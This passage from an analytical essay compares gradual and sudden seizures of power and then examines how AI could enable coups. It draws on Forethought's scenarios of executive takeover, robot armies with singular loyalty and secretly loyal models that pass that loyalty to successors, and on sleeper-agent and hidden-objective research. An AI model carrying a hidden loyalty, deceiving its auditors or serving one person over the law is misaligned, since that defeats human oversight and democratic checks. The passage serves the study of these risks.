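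A blocked incumbent may also find another legal route. Like Fujimori, Chávez faced an unfriendly Congress, but the Supreme Court's ruling let him bypass it through a referendum. Weyland describes how President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras tried to follow Chávez's example by calling an assembly of his own. The Honduran Congress, courts and army all opposed the plan, and a coup removed Zelaya in June 2009. Whether such a route works depends on who would have to cooperate, and a president may not know whether they will until he or she tries it.

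Presidents who meet no resistance do more damage to democracy than those who are blocked, although blocked presidents may account for many of the dramatic televised crises. *Presidential hegemony and democratic backsliding in Latin America, 1925-2016* (2018) measures how far presidents controlled the legislature and the courts in 18 countries, and finds that this control was a major driver of democratic instability. Its results challenge the traditional worry about deadlock.

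### Outsiders who hold part of the state

Outsiders are supposed to have no gradual route at all, but in Czechoslovakia the Communists seem to have found one.

Czechoslovakia's Communists joined a coalition government in April 1945 and took the ministries of the interior, information and agriculture. The interior ministry let them appoint police commanders. The agriculture ministry let them hand out farmland confiscated from Germans, which won them voters. In the free election of May 1946 they came first with 38 percent, and their leader, Klement Gottwald, became prime minister.

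The case is complicated because Gottwald, a Communist, headed the government from July 1946 and was then no longer an outsider by the definitions used here. The outsider phase lasted a little over a year, during which the party gained a great deal through small, mostly lawful steps. It used the same kind of powers that a president uses, since a minister can appoint policemen without heading the cabinet.

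Czechoslovakia's Communists worked patiently from inside ministries for three years, then took control of the government in five days in February 1948. An election was due that May, and they had reason to think they would lose votes, so they were running out of time. The crisis began when the cabinet majority told the interior minister to reverse his removal of eight non-Communist police commanders in Prague, and he ignored it. Twelve of the 26 ministers resigned in protest, expecting President Edvard Beneš to refuse their resignations or call an early election. But twelve were not a majority, so the government didn't fall. The Communists armed a workers' militia and sent their supporters to occupy ministries and party offices, and after five days Beneš accepted a new cabinet under their control.

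Armies can also gain power gradually. After mass protests forced out President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, Egypt's generals ran the country directly for sixteen months. In June 2012, they issued a declaration giving themselves legislative authority and full control of military affairs, just before the elected president, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, took office. Morsi cancelled the declaration in August, retired the two most senior generals and appointed Abdel Fattah el-Sisi as defence minister. The army still recovered most of its privileges. The constitution that Morsi's allies wrote that December reserved the defence ministry for an officer and moved the military budget to a council on which officers had strong influence.

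On 1 July 2013, during huge protests against President Morsi, Sisi gave the politicians 48 hours to settle their differences. On 3 July he removed Morsi. Another constitution in January 2014 gave the generals a veto over the choice of defence minister for two presidential terms, and Sisi won the presidency that May.

So the army gained vetoes and control of its budget in steps, some of them lawful, while it didn't head the executive. Under the argument, an outsider shouldn't be able to gain this much this way. But the army took the presidency in a coup. Its lawful gains protected it from the executive, and its vetoes would not have turned into the power to govern if the generals had waited. The sixteen months of direct rule make the case even less clear, because the generals were effectively the government then.

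Myanmar's army had stronger vetoes and still staged a coup in February 2021. The constitution it wrote in 2008 gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any constitutional amendment, and the right to choose three ministers, including those in charge of defence and the police. The army could have kept these powers for decades, but its commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, could not keep his job. He was five months from retirement age when he seized power.

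Legislators may be the clearest case of outsiders who move slowly. In Peru, Castillo's failure left Congress as the stronger branch, and Review of Democracy describes how its leading parties, none of whose members involved headed the executive, slowly captured power. Congress had already chosen six of the seven judges on the Constitutional Tribunal in 2022. In 2024 it voted to bar two members of the board that appoints judges and prosecutors from public office, and in 2025 it removed Castillo's successor, Dina Boluarte. In Guatemala, prosecutors and judges led a similar assault on democratic institutions between 2017 and 2024.

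Partial office explains these cases well. Ministers, generals, legislators and prosecutors all have some legal powers, which they can use to gain more. The original argument wrongly tied such powers to one office, when a constitution spreads them over many. But it holds for most colonels, whose powers don't extend outside the army.

### Outsiders beyond the state's reach

Some insurgents gain power gradually without holding even partial office, by governing territory before they take the capital. By 1945 the Chinese Communists governed areas with, by their own count, more than 90 million people, where they collected taxes, redistributed land and ran courts. They took Beijing in January 1949, almost two decades after setting up their first substantial territory. In Syria, the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham backed a civil administration in the province of Idlib from 2017. In November 2024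 it launched an offensive and reached Damascus in eleven days.

Such groups can appoint judges and raise taxes without the legal right to, because people in their territory obey them. Unlike conspirators in a capital city, they can also survive for years after they are exposed. An insurgent commander in remote mountains may have a more secure position than a president facing hostile legislators.

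A secure base doesn't necessarily lead to national power, though. The FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, fought for half a century and controlled large rural areas for much of that time, then gave up its weapons under a 2016 peace agreement. Running a village's courts gives a group no power over the ministries in the capital. As in Egypt and Czechoslovakia, successful insurgents often build strength slowly and then take national power quickly.

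### A revised claim

Whether actors can use their existing powers to gain more, and how long they expect to keep those powers, explain the cases better than who heads the executive. Actors tend to move gradually when they can use their powers this way and have plenty of time. If they lack such powers or expect to lose their position soon, they tend to act abruptly, if at all.

A little arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Suppose a gradual plan takes *n* years and would work with probability *q* if the actor stayed in position throughout. Let *s* be the chance of keeping the position from one year to the next, and *p* the chance that a single stroke would work. The gradual plan is the better bet when

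*q* × *sⁿ* > *p*

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.9, *n* is four years and *p* is 0.5. An actor with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year completes the gradual plan with probability 0.73, which is better than the single stroke's 0.5. At 80 percent a year the probability falls to 0.37, and the stroke is better. The two options are equal at about 86 percent. Hostile judges or legislators lower *q* rather than the chance of survival. If they cut *q* to 0.4, the stroke is better even for someone who is certain to stay in office, as it is for a colonel, whose *q* is close to zero.

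The formula leaves out the consequences of failure, which are usually far worse for a self-coup than for a lost vote on an amendment. Incumbents can therefore be expected to stick with gradual methods even when the formula slightly favors a self-coup. The formula also leaves out the option of stopping, which Menem and Uribe chose.

The head of an executive usually has many levers and a fixed term, and a colonel usually has neither, so a person's title is a rough guide to their levers and time. The guide fails when the title doesn't match what the person actually has. Castillo was president, but he had few usable levers and perhaps a few hours, and he acted suddenly, as a plotter would. The Czechoslovak Communists moved gradually, like incumbents, and in 1945 they had ministries that they expected to keep.

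If this is right, threatening to remove an incumbent is risky, because it shortens the time the incumbent expects to have. Cleary and Öztürk compare five countries and find that attempts to force leaders out before the end of their terms contributed to democratic breakdown, while more moderate opposition helped democracy last until the next election. But oppositions may turn to such attempts where the incumbent is already most dangerous, so it is hard to tell how much damage the attempts themselves did. Readiness to remove an incumbent can also stop a takeover, as it did when Congress removed Castillo.

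The revised claim is tentative because it was drawn from the cases that broke the old rule, so it naturally fits them better. Expected time is also a belief, and after a sudden move a historian can nearly always find a threat that would explain it. Yoon, for example, had more than two years left and no removal vote pending, and one can call him desperate only by taking his own account of the deadlock seriously. To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher would have to measure both conditions before anything happened, for instance by the incumbent's share of seats, the votes needed for removal, the days left in the term or a general's retirement date, and include all the presidents who scored badly on these measures and did nothing.

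Incumbents who have time to act gradually may also choose to act quickly. Orbán had a secure four-year term in Hungary but moved quickly because his supermajority gave him little reason to wait.

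## How does AI change what a head of government can do within the law?

A head of government's powers depend on the people who carry them out. A president may have the authority to investigate every critic's taxes, but inspectors have to read the accounts, and some will refuse or call a reporter. Capable AI could read the accounts, and it might never refuse. An incumbent could therefore gain a great deal of practical power without a change in the law, and complete in months a series of lawful steps that once took years.

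### An army that obeys one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the Forethought study of AI-enabled coups, worry about AI systems with a singular loyalty, meaning that they openly obey one leader ahead of the law or the institution. (A secret loyalty is a hidden one.)

In their military example, tension is rising between a country and a powerful rival. Officials fear falling behind, so they rush to buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. So in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order, including one that helps the head of state stage a coup.

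A president who is not planning a coup when military robots are introduced may still want them to be obedient, for the same reasons as any other commander, and current practice supports the request. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for checking that the instructions are legal. Davidson remarked on AXRP that nobody has ever had drones check the law before they act. Leaving the check to operators works while they can refuse, but if robots replace them too and still only follow instructions, nobody will check whether the instructions are legal.

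A better rule is hard to write because a robot that refuses illegal orders needs some way to decide what is illegal when the president and the courts disagree, or when it has only some of the facts. Few generals will want to depend on its decision in a war.

Davidson said that a robot army that did whatever the president said would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, which is clearly designed to limit the president's control over the military, whose members are loyal to the Constitution. But its drafters did not have robots in mind, and Davidson could not be confident that a line-by-line reading would rule out such an army. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, found this more worrying because the Supreme Court leans towards what the text says over what its drafters intended. The text does give Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, so Congress could settle the question by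 statute, if it could get past a presidential veto.

Davidson argued that a president would do all of this in public, claiming a legitimate reason for each change and defeating opponents along the way. The president would therefore not have to worry for years about discovery, as an AI company executive would after building a hidden loyalty into a model.

Davidson also expects such a president to use as little force as possible, because looking legitimate helps. The robots might send protesters home without shooting anyone. The president ignores one court ruling and then another, and people gradually realise that nobody can enforce the rulings.

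### More enforcement and fewer refusals

A president can benefit from AI long before robots replace soldiers. Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would let leaders use those powers fully. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2025) works out what this could mean in American law. He argues that it would require only AI that existed when he wrote or would arrive within a few years.

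American courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, partly because agencies have to ration scarce resources. If AI can detect every violation, that scarcity goes away. A president could then argue that the constitutional duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed permits or even requires total enforcement. Rozenshtein's example is a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each person. Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases, so enforcing every law as written would be harsher than Congress intended.

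Selective enforcement would be more useful against opponents than total enforcement, which would hit the president's supporters too. At present, finding an offence to charge takes investigators' time. Suppose a thorough search turns up a chargeable offence for one person in twenty. A government that can search the records of 100 opponents will find about five cases, and one that can search 100,000 will find about 5,000. Each charge might be sound on its own facts, but the government would be abusing its power by choosing whom to search, and a defendant would struggle to prove that.

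AI could also replace officials who might refuse orders. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, a general, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thinks the difficulty of getting orders carried out has constrained presidents more than the Constitution has. Civil servants can delay or misread an instruction, and often they don't know what the president wants.

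Rozenshtein sees an early sign of change in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later asked employees to describe their weekly accomplishments and used AI to judge whether their work was critical. Rozenshtein argues that the same technology could search every government email for dissent. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could also check each memo against the president's likely opinion, including on subjects the president has never thought about. Sorting email replies is much more limited, but it required no new law, and Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download Llama and run it.

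In Forethought's version, a popular president orders AI systems for the whole executive branch that prioritize presidential directives and check only minimally for legality. The press objects and officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead. The resignations may help the president, because AI can fill the vacant posts. Forethought worries most about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

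AI might also weaken a government's reasons to keep citizens content. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their people. A government that taxed a few very rich AI companies could be in a similar position. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson argued that industrialisation helped democracy because a country gained from having an educated and free population, and that AI may reverse this. This effect would probably take much longer than the others, because AI would first have to replace a large part of the workforce.

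### The executive coup, step by step

Governments have legitimate reasons to bring AI development under their own control. A single project could be easier to protect from spies and terrorists, and it could pool scarce computer chips. A US congressional commission has called for an effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Centralizing AI development wouldn't automatically give the president control of it. When the United States placed atomic research under a civilian commission in 1946, Congress set up a powerful committee of its own to oversee the commission.

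Forethought's executive-coup scenario begins with centralization and ends with the abolition of the legislature. The legality of each step depends on the country but can be roughly assessed for a constitutional democracy.

| Step | Would it be lawful? |
|---|---|
| The head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security | Yes, if the legislature authorizes it |
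| The head of state gets exclusive personal access to a huge and highly capable AI workforce | Unclear, since few laws deal with the question |
| The ruling party wins landslides with AI-designed messages and influence campaigns | Persuasion is lawful, but using a state agency for party campaigning often isn't |
| The AI systems watch the population and pick opponents to take to court | Partly, depending on surveillance law and on proof of political motive |
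| They attack critical infrastructure and make a foreign power look responsible | No |
| The head of state invokes emergency powers | In form, but on a fraudulent basis |
| The head of state dissolves the legislature and installs a new governing body | No |

The scenario clearly stops being lawful at the fake foreign attack. The head of state can defend each earlier step openly, but the attack has to stay secret, as did Yoon's drone flights into North Korea. The head of state then risks exposure, as a plotter would, although if AI systems do the work, there may be no human accomplices to reveal the plan.

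The scenario would work about as well with a real attack. In an October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein describes a hypothetical one in which a foreign adversary uses AI against the power grid or the banks. The president invokes emergency laws within hours and starts monitoring network traffic. The crisis passes in two days, but the monitoring stays. More than 40 declared national emergencies were in force in the United States at the time of the lecture. With a real emergency, the head of state may do nothing plainly illegal until the final step. Even that step may be unnecessary, because a leader who wins every election and controls the courts can leave parliament in place, as Orbán did.

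The landslides are the weakest part of the scenario. Davidson recalled on AXRP an experiment on a Reddit debating forum, in which AI-written comments ranked close to the best human ones, as evidence that AI is already persuasive. But changing minds on a forum is much easier than winning a national election against an opposition with its own advisers and AI. Exclusive access is therefore very important to the scenario, and a head of state would have to intervene heavily in how companies develop AI to get it.

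### Do lawful steps within months still count as gradual?

Some people who work on AI safety think the US president and China's general secretary have the easiest path to permanent control because they already hold so much power, and that more elaborate scenarios distract from this danger. On their view, a rapid AI transition would look like an emergency, and emergencies give the executive wide discretion. The executive would naturally take charge of any technology that threatened the state, and most officials would help. Few of the early steps would be flagrantly illegal, so subordinates would have little reason to refuse. Courts tend to defer on national security and take months to rule, and elections are years apart. By the time courts or voters responded, the executive might have enough force to ignore them.

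According to the same argument, a rapid transition would give leaders new motives. A president might fear losing control to a foreign power, a domestic rival or the AI systems themselves, and might think it reckless to hand such powers to a successor. The usual reasons for restraint would also weaken. A president who expects the next election to matter, or expects opponents to return to office and retaliate, has reason to be careful. Both expectations may disappear if everyone believes the next eighteen months will settle permanently who holds power.

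Steps like these would still be incremental in the sense that none is decisive alone, and an incremental takeover can be quick. Hitler went from the chancellorship to the Enabling Act in 52 days. But a gradual takeover normally gives its opponents time to respond, and whether they have enough time depends on how fast the steps come compared with how fast the checks on them work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover needs ten steps and that a court takes a year to rule on each one. If each step takes four months, the court rules on the first just as the government finishes the fourth, and it can still stop the other six. If each step takes one month, the government finishes all ten about three months before the first ruling. The steps are the same in both cases and may be equally lawful, but in the second the court rules too late to stop any of them. A court that can suspend a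 step within a month, before ruling on it fully, could stop the faster government after its second step.

Speed also changes which incumbents would choose the gradual route. In the earlier example, a leader has an 80 percent chance of staying in office each year, a four-year plan succeeds with probability 0.37, and a self-coup succeeds with probability 0.5. If AI cuts the plan to six months, its probability of success rises to 0.80. Insecure leaders, who used to have reason to gamble on a self-coup, might then prefer a quick series of lawful steps. Moving fast could alarm people and make the plan less likely to work, but the self-coup would become the better choice again only if the plan's chance of working for a leader who stays in office fell from 0.9 to below about 0.56.

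AI could most speed up the steps the executive can take alone, such as investigations, surveillance, procurement and replacing staff. It can draft a thousand pages of law overnight, but it can't make a judge retire or supply the votes for a constitutional amendment. Magyar's government could move quickly because it had a two-thirds majority, and AI would not have given Castillo the votes he lacked. Robots also take time to build and deploy.

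### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, an AI company, fought openly over who could set limits on military AI. The Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) had been using special versions of Anthropic's model, Claude, since March 2025. The terms of use had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

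The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. Several agencies cut off access that day or within the week. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

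The government's argument was about democratic control as well as security. Elected leaders and the people they appoint decide how the armed forces fight, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said that in December 2025 the company's leaders had suggested the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits.

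Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular operation and that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that the wider penalties were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different statute. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, partly because its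 built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that it involved the ordinary commercial model. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the label "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

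Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither side in the dispute wanted an AI system with singular loyalty, meaning one that obeys the president ahead of the law. But a promise to allow all lawful uses gives a great deal of power to whoever decides what is lawful, and at first that is usually the executive. If Congress has not updated the law on surveillance, the promise covers whatever the old law allows. Letting Anthropic set limits on the army also has a drawback, because nobody elected its managers and voters can't take that power away from them.

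The dispute is mixed evidence on whether courts are too slow. The executive went from ultimatum to government-wide ban in three days, and the final rulings took six or seven months. But Lawfare notes that Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March, within weeks of the ban. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the label under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. So one court acted quickly enough to matter, but the other deferred because of the war, as the pessimists would predict. Anthropic's refusal also did little to hinder the government, because another supplier was available the same day.

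### Can anyone push back?

Opponents will have AI too, and it should help them explain the technical changes that a gradual takeover relies on. A small newspaper with a good model could read thousands of pages of new laws in an afternoon and show how they fit together, and lawyers could challenge them the same week. This argument is fairly convincing as long as the two sides are fighting over votes and court cases.

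The argument that equally good AI outside the government would check a president is less convincing once the government has automated its own offices and weapons, because the president decides how those systems behave. Davidson points out that nobody outside the government can load different software onto the government's robots. Similarly, an opposition party's AI can recommend that a ministry do something, but it has no legal authority to do it itself.

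Officials and judges can refuse a leader's orders, and some have. Yoon's soldiers used only limited force at South Korea's National Assembly, and Peru's army refused to follow Castillo. If obedient machines had guarded the assembly building in Seoul, the vote that ended martial law might not have happened.

Courts have also stopped presidents in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and he obeyed the ruling and gave the mills back. Rozenshtein treats that case, and some of those on detention after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as exceptions to a long record of deference. The replies that rely on officials refusing illegal orders assume that people still hold the posts when the orders come. Those people can also refuse to install systems that would carry out illegal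 orders, but this is harder, because an order to buy new software is legal and an official who resists it may lose the job.

Finally, one could reply that rich, established democracies hardly ever fall to their own leaders. Djuve's data include no incumbent takeovers in the most democratic countries, and Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the most extreme cases have not begun in mature democracies like the United States.

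According to the AI safety argument about executive power, this is less reassuring than it may seem. The modern danger is an elected leader, while people who say that coups don't happen in stable democracies are often thinking of generals. Some reassuring generalisations also seem weaker given that Argentina was among the richest countries in the world before its run of coups and Chile was a stable democracy until 1973. And the cases aren't independent, because the same technologies and ideologies shaped many countries at once.

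A record with no takeovers is also compatible with a worrying level of risk. If established democracies had gone a combined 1,500 years without a takeover, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.2 percent a year per country. (The 1,500 figure is invented, and the calculation treats each year as independent, which makes the record look more informative than it is.) At that rate, we would expect 0.6 takeovers in a decade across thirty such democracies.

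The more important question is why established democracies have been safe. If the reason is mostly wealth or habit, AI may not change much. If it is mostly that a president needs thousands of people to cooperate and they won't, we can't use their record to predict what happens when machines can replace those people, because it comes from a time when machines couldn't. Both reasons probably matter. The pessimists concede that democracies have also come through existential threats with their institutions intact, but add that the threat was usually a clear external enemy and that people expected normal politics to resume afterwards.

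### Where courts were already weak

Davidson considers China and Russia to be at very high risk of an executive coup, because their leaders have already completed at least half the steps. "Coup" may be the wrong word there, since AI would mostly make an existing system permanent. Legality also matters less, because a leader who controls the courts and the legislature can make almost any step lawful, so there is no equivalent of the point in Forethought's scenario where the steps become illegal.

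An autocrat still needs officers who will shoot and allies who won't rebel. In Svolik's model, the threat of rebellion forces the ruler to share power. Security forces made up of machines loyal only to the ruler would remove that threat. The ruler would not have to buy off generals or fear that they would conspire, and could eventually replace even close supporters.

The ruler's allies can see this too, so automation could provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. Replacing soldiers with robots is an enormous purge, and it would take years, which gives officers time to strike first. Sudduth's model of purges suggests that rulers will attempt it when their officers are temporarily weak. A careful ruler might also start with something that looks harmless, like border surveillance or logistics, and call it modernisation.

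AI may matter most in countries with moderate constraints on the ruler, where Djuve found incumbent takeovers most likely. Leaders there already have the motive, and many lack only the staff to watch every opponent and the certainty that the police will obey.

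## Must AI company leaders, their staff and military officers act suddenly?

The head of an AI company has lawful authority inside the firm, much like an incumbent's, but none over the state. They can hire and fire, set budgets, choose who gets to use the newest model and decide how engineers train the next one, but they can't appoint a judge, sign a decree or give orders to the police.

If whether people act gradually or suddenly depends on the powers they can use and the time they expect to have, company leaders should be able to increase their control of the company gradually and legally. They would still have to act suddenly to take over a government, as a colonel would, unless a company can gain political power gradually.

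### Control of the company

Forethought gives an example of how a leader might gain more control. A leading AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but management argues that this would harm productivity, and wins. Nobody in the example is plotting anything, but the company now has a workforce that will do things its engineers might have refused, such as giving the next model a hidden loyalty, which may be legal.

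Executives could then ask for more of the company's computing power, or argue that monitoring slows them down and ask for unmonitored use of the most capable models. Forethought expects employees to find such requests hard to resist. For now executives need their employees, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

The brief removal of Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, showed how much employees can matter. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety.

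The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but still lost. Like many failed plotters, they announced a result before they had won over the people whose cooperation they needed. Altman's support came from employees whom OpenAI could not replace. But if AI systems did most of the research, a walkout would matter much less, and a similar dispute might depend on who controlled those systems. The board could use that control to enforce a dismissal, but if the chief executive had it, he or she could ignore the dismissal, at least until a court intervened.

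In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public mission alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But according to Not For Private Gain, an advocacy campaign, the Foundation is not the only one that can remove directors, so it may be unable to protect a director whom others want to remove.

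Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to overrule the company they would have to overrule a board they belong to. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, observes the company's board without a vote. Normally, Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

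Internal checks also depend on accurate information. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified in a May 2026 deposition that Altman had incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

Altman's authority does not seem to rest on ownership, since he was reportedly taking no shares in the new company (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). He may also have a smaller part in running it than his title suggests. By August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was in charge of daily operations, according to a Verge article discussed in Parekh's *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026).

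Outside pressure on OpenAI has been uneven. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's change of structure (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Shareholders could matter more if OpenAI goes public. In July it added the heads of two banks to its boards with a possible 2027 listing in view (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and said that safety had to come first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*).

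Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, divides control differently. Its founders together keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, but a trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this was a gamble on the trustees' character. He had also seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

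In law, the head of an AI company is less secure than most presidents. A president usually has a fixed term, and cutting it short often takes a supermajority of legislators. A chief executive can be removed at any time, much as a prime minister can lose a confidence vote. The events of 2023 suggest that the job is safer in practice, at least for a leader whom staff and investors want to keep. So it is hard to say whether a company leader with political ambitions would feel pressure to act quickly.

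### Three sudden routes

Forethought describes three ways in which a company leader might make the jump from running a firm to running a country.

The first is secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could have it make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually loyal systems would be at work in ministries and the army. The chief executive could then use them to take power at any time. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the study, told 80,000 Hours that the takeover might not be dramatic. The systems could ignore certain orders and follow others, and nobody would need to capture a radio station.

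Another route is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may hold dangerous ones back for longer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the research group Apollo Research, illustrates how much a delay could matter. It starts from an estimate that better algorithms make AI about three times more efficient each year. If a company's own AI raised that to nine times, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. By the same arithmetic, a rival still improving threefold a year would be a third as efficient after one year and a ninth as efficient after two. Because this lead comes from software, outsiders would see no new data centres to warn them.

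The last route is to build a private military force quickly. Raising an army has always taken many people and a long time, which makes it hard to hide. Forethought imagines a company whose AI automates first its own research and then physical work. The company becomes enormously rich and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive switches the factories to making weapons and seizes power.

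Only the last step in each of these routes is sudden. Passing a loyalty through several generations of models could take years, and the factory owner spends most of that scenario running a business. The threat of a break-up then prompts the seizure, much as the defence ministry's deadline prompted Prigozhin's march. The chief executive needn't have planned the seizure beforehand. This fits the revised claim that people who expect to lose their position soon tend to act abruptly.

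### What a company would have to hide

On AXRP, Davidson compared a company's position with a president's. A company has exclusive access to its best models by default because it makes them, while a president has to obtain that access. But a president can openly demand that AI systems be loyal to the president, whereas a company has to keep any loyalty to its chief executive secret, because no army would knowingly buy weapons that obey the supplier's chief executive.

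The loyalty also has to stay secret for a long time. Davidson imagines someone exposing the plot by applying a new kind of test to a stored copy of a model five years after the company trained it. Employees may also run tests that the plotters did not expect, or come across records of the training. If the chance of discovery were 15 percent each year (an invented figure), the loyalty would have a 44 percent chance (0.85^5) of staying secret for five years. The real risk would probably be low in most years and high in the year when someone develops a better test. The plotters can't know when that will be, so they may not know until late whether the plan is feasible.

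The army is a further obstacle. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems, rather than a general-purpose model, to control weapons directly. A company would have to make enough of them answer to its leader without the army or its contractors noticing. Armed forces already look for foreign tampering, and they may suspect there are Chinese spies in AI companies. But the company wouldn't need every system. Like a human plotter, it could succeed with a small part of the forces if the rest did nothing.

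Ordinary arms manufacturers don't seem to stage coups. Davidson knew of no case and suggested two reasons: soldiers, who are loyal to the law, must operate their weapons, and governments buy from several firms, which would have to conspire together. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company wouldn't need to conspire with other firms.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, offered a more hopeful argument. A company that can build a model with a hidden loyalty has learned that models can hide their aims, so it should worry that this one has aims of its own. The heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives, so even a 5 percent chance that the model would take over for itself might put them off trying to take power.

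Davidson was not persuaded. He argued that a company could have better tests than any outsider, so a model trained to pass outsiders' tests might still be caught by the company's own. He also expects companies to release models widely despite some risk of hidden aims, so a plot might add little to the risk they already accepted. But he agreed with Filan that a plotter would want to get the model into the army before rival companies supplied most of the army's AI, and that a company afraid of its own model would hesitate to do so.

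Research suggests that in 2025 people could give AI models hidden objectives but struggled to hide them well. Researchers had demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Forethought judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that secretly adding it to a prominent model would be very difficult. In an experiment published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, had much less access to the model and its training data.

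Models have become far more capable since then. That should help both people who want to hide a loyalty and people who look for one, and it isn't clear who has gained more. Forethought worries that if a company with a large lead hid a loyalty, the auditors looking for it would have weaker AI than the company.

### Influence without a seizure

Companies can gain power over a government without seizing it by winning contracts, buying competitors, lobbying legislators and selling ministries software that officials come to rely on. These steps are usually lawful, and no single contract or merger determines who governs. Companies therefore have a gradual route to power, which outsiders are thought to lack.

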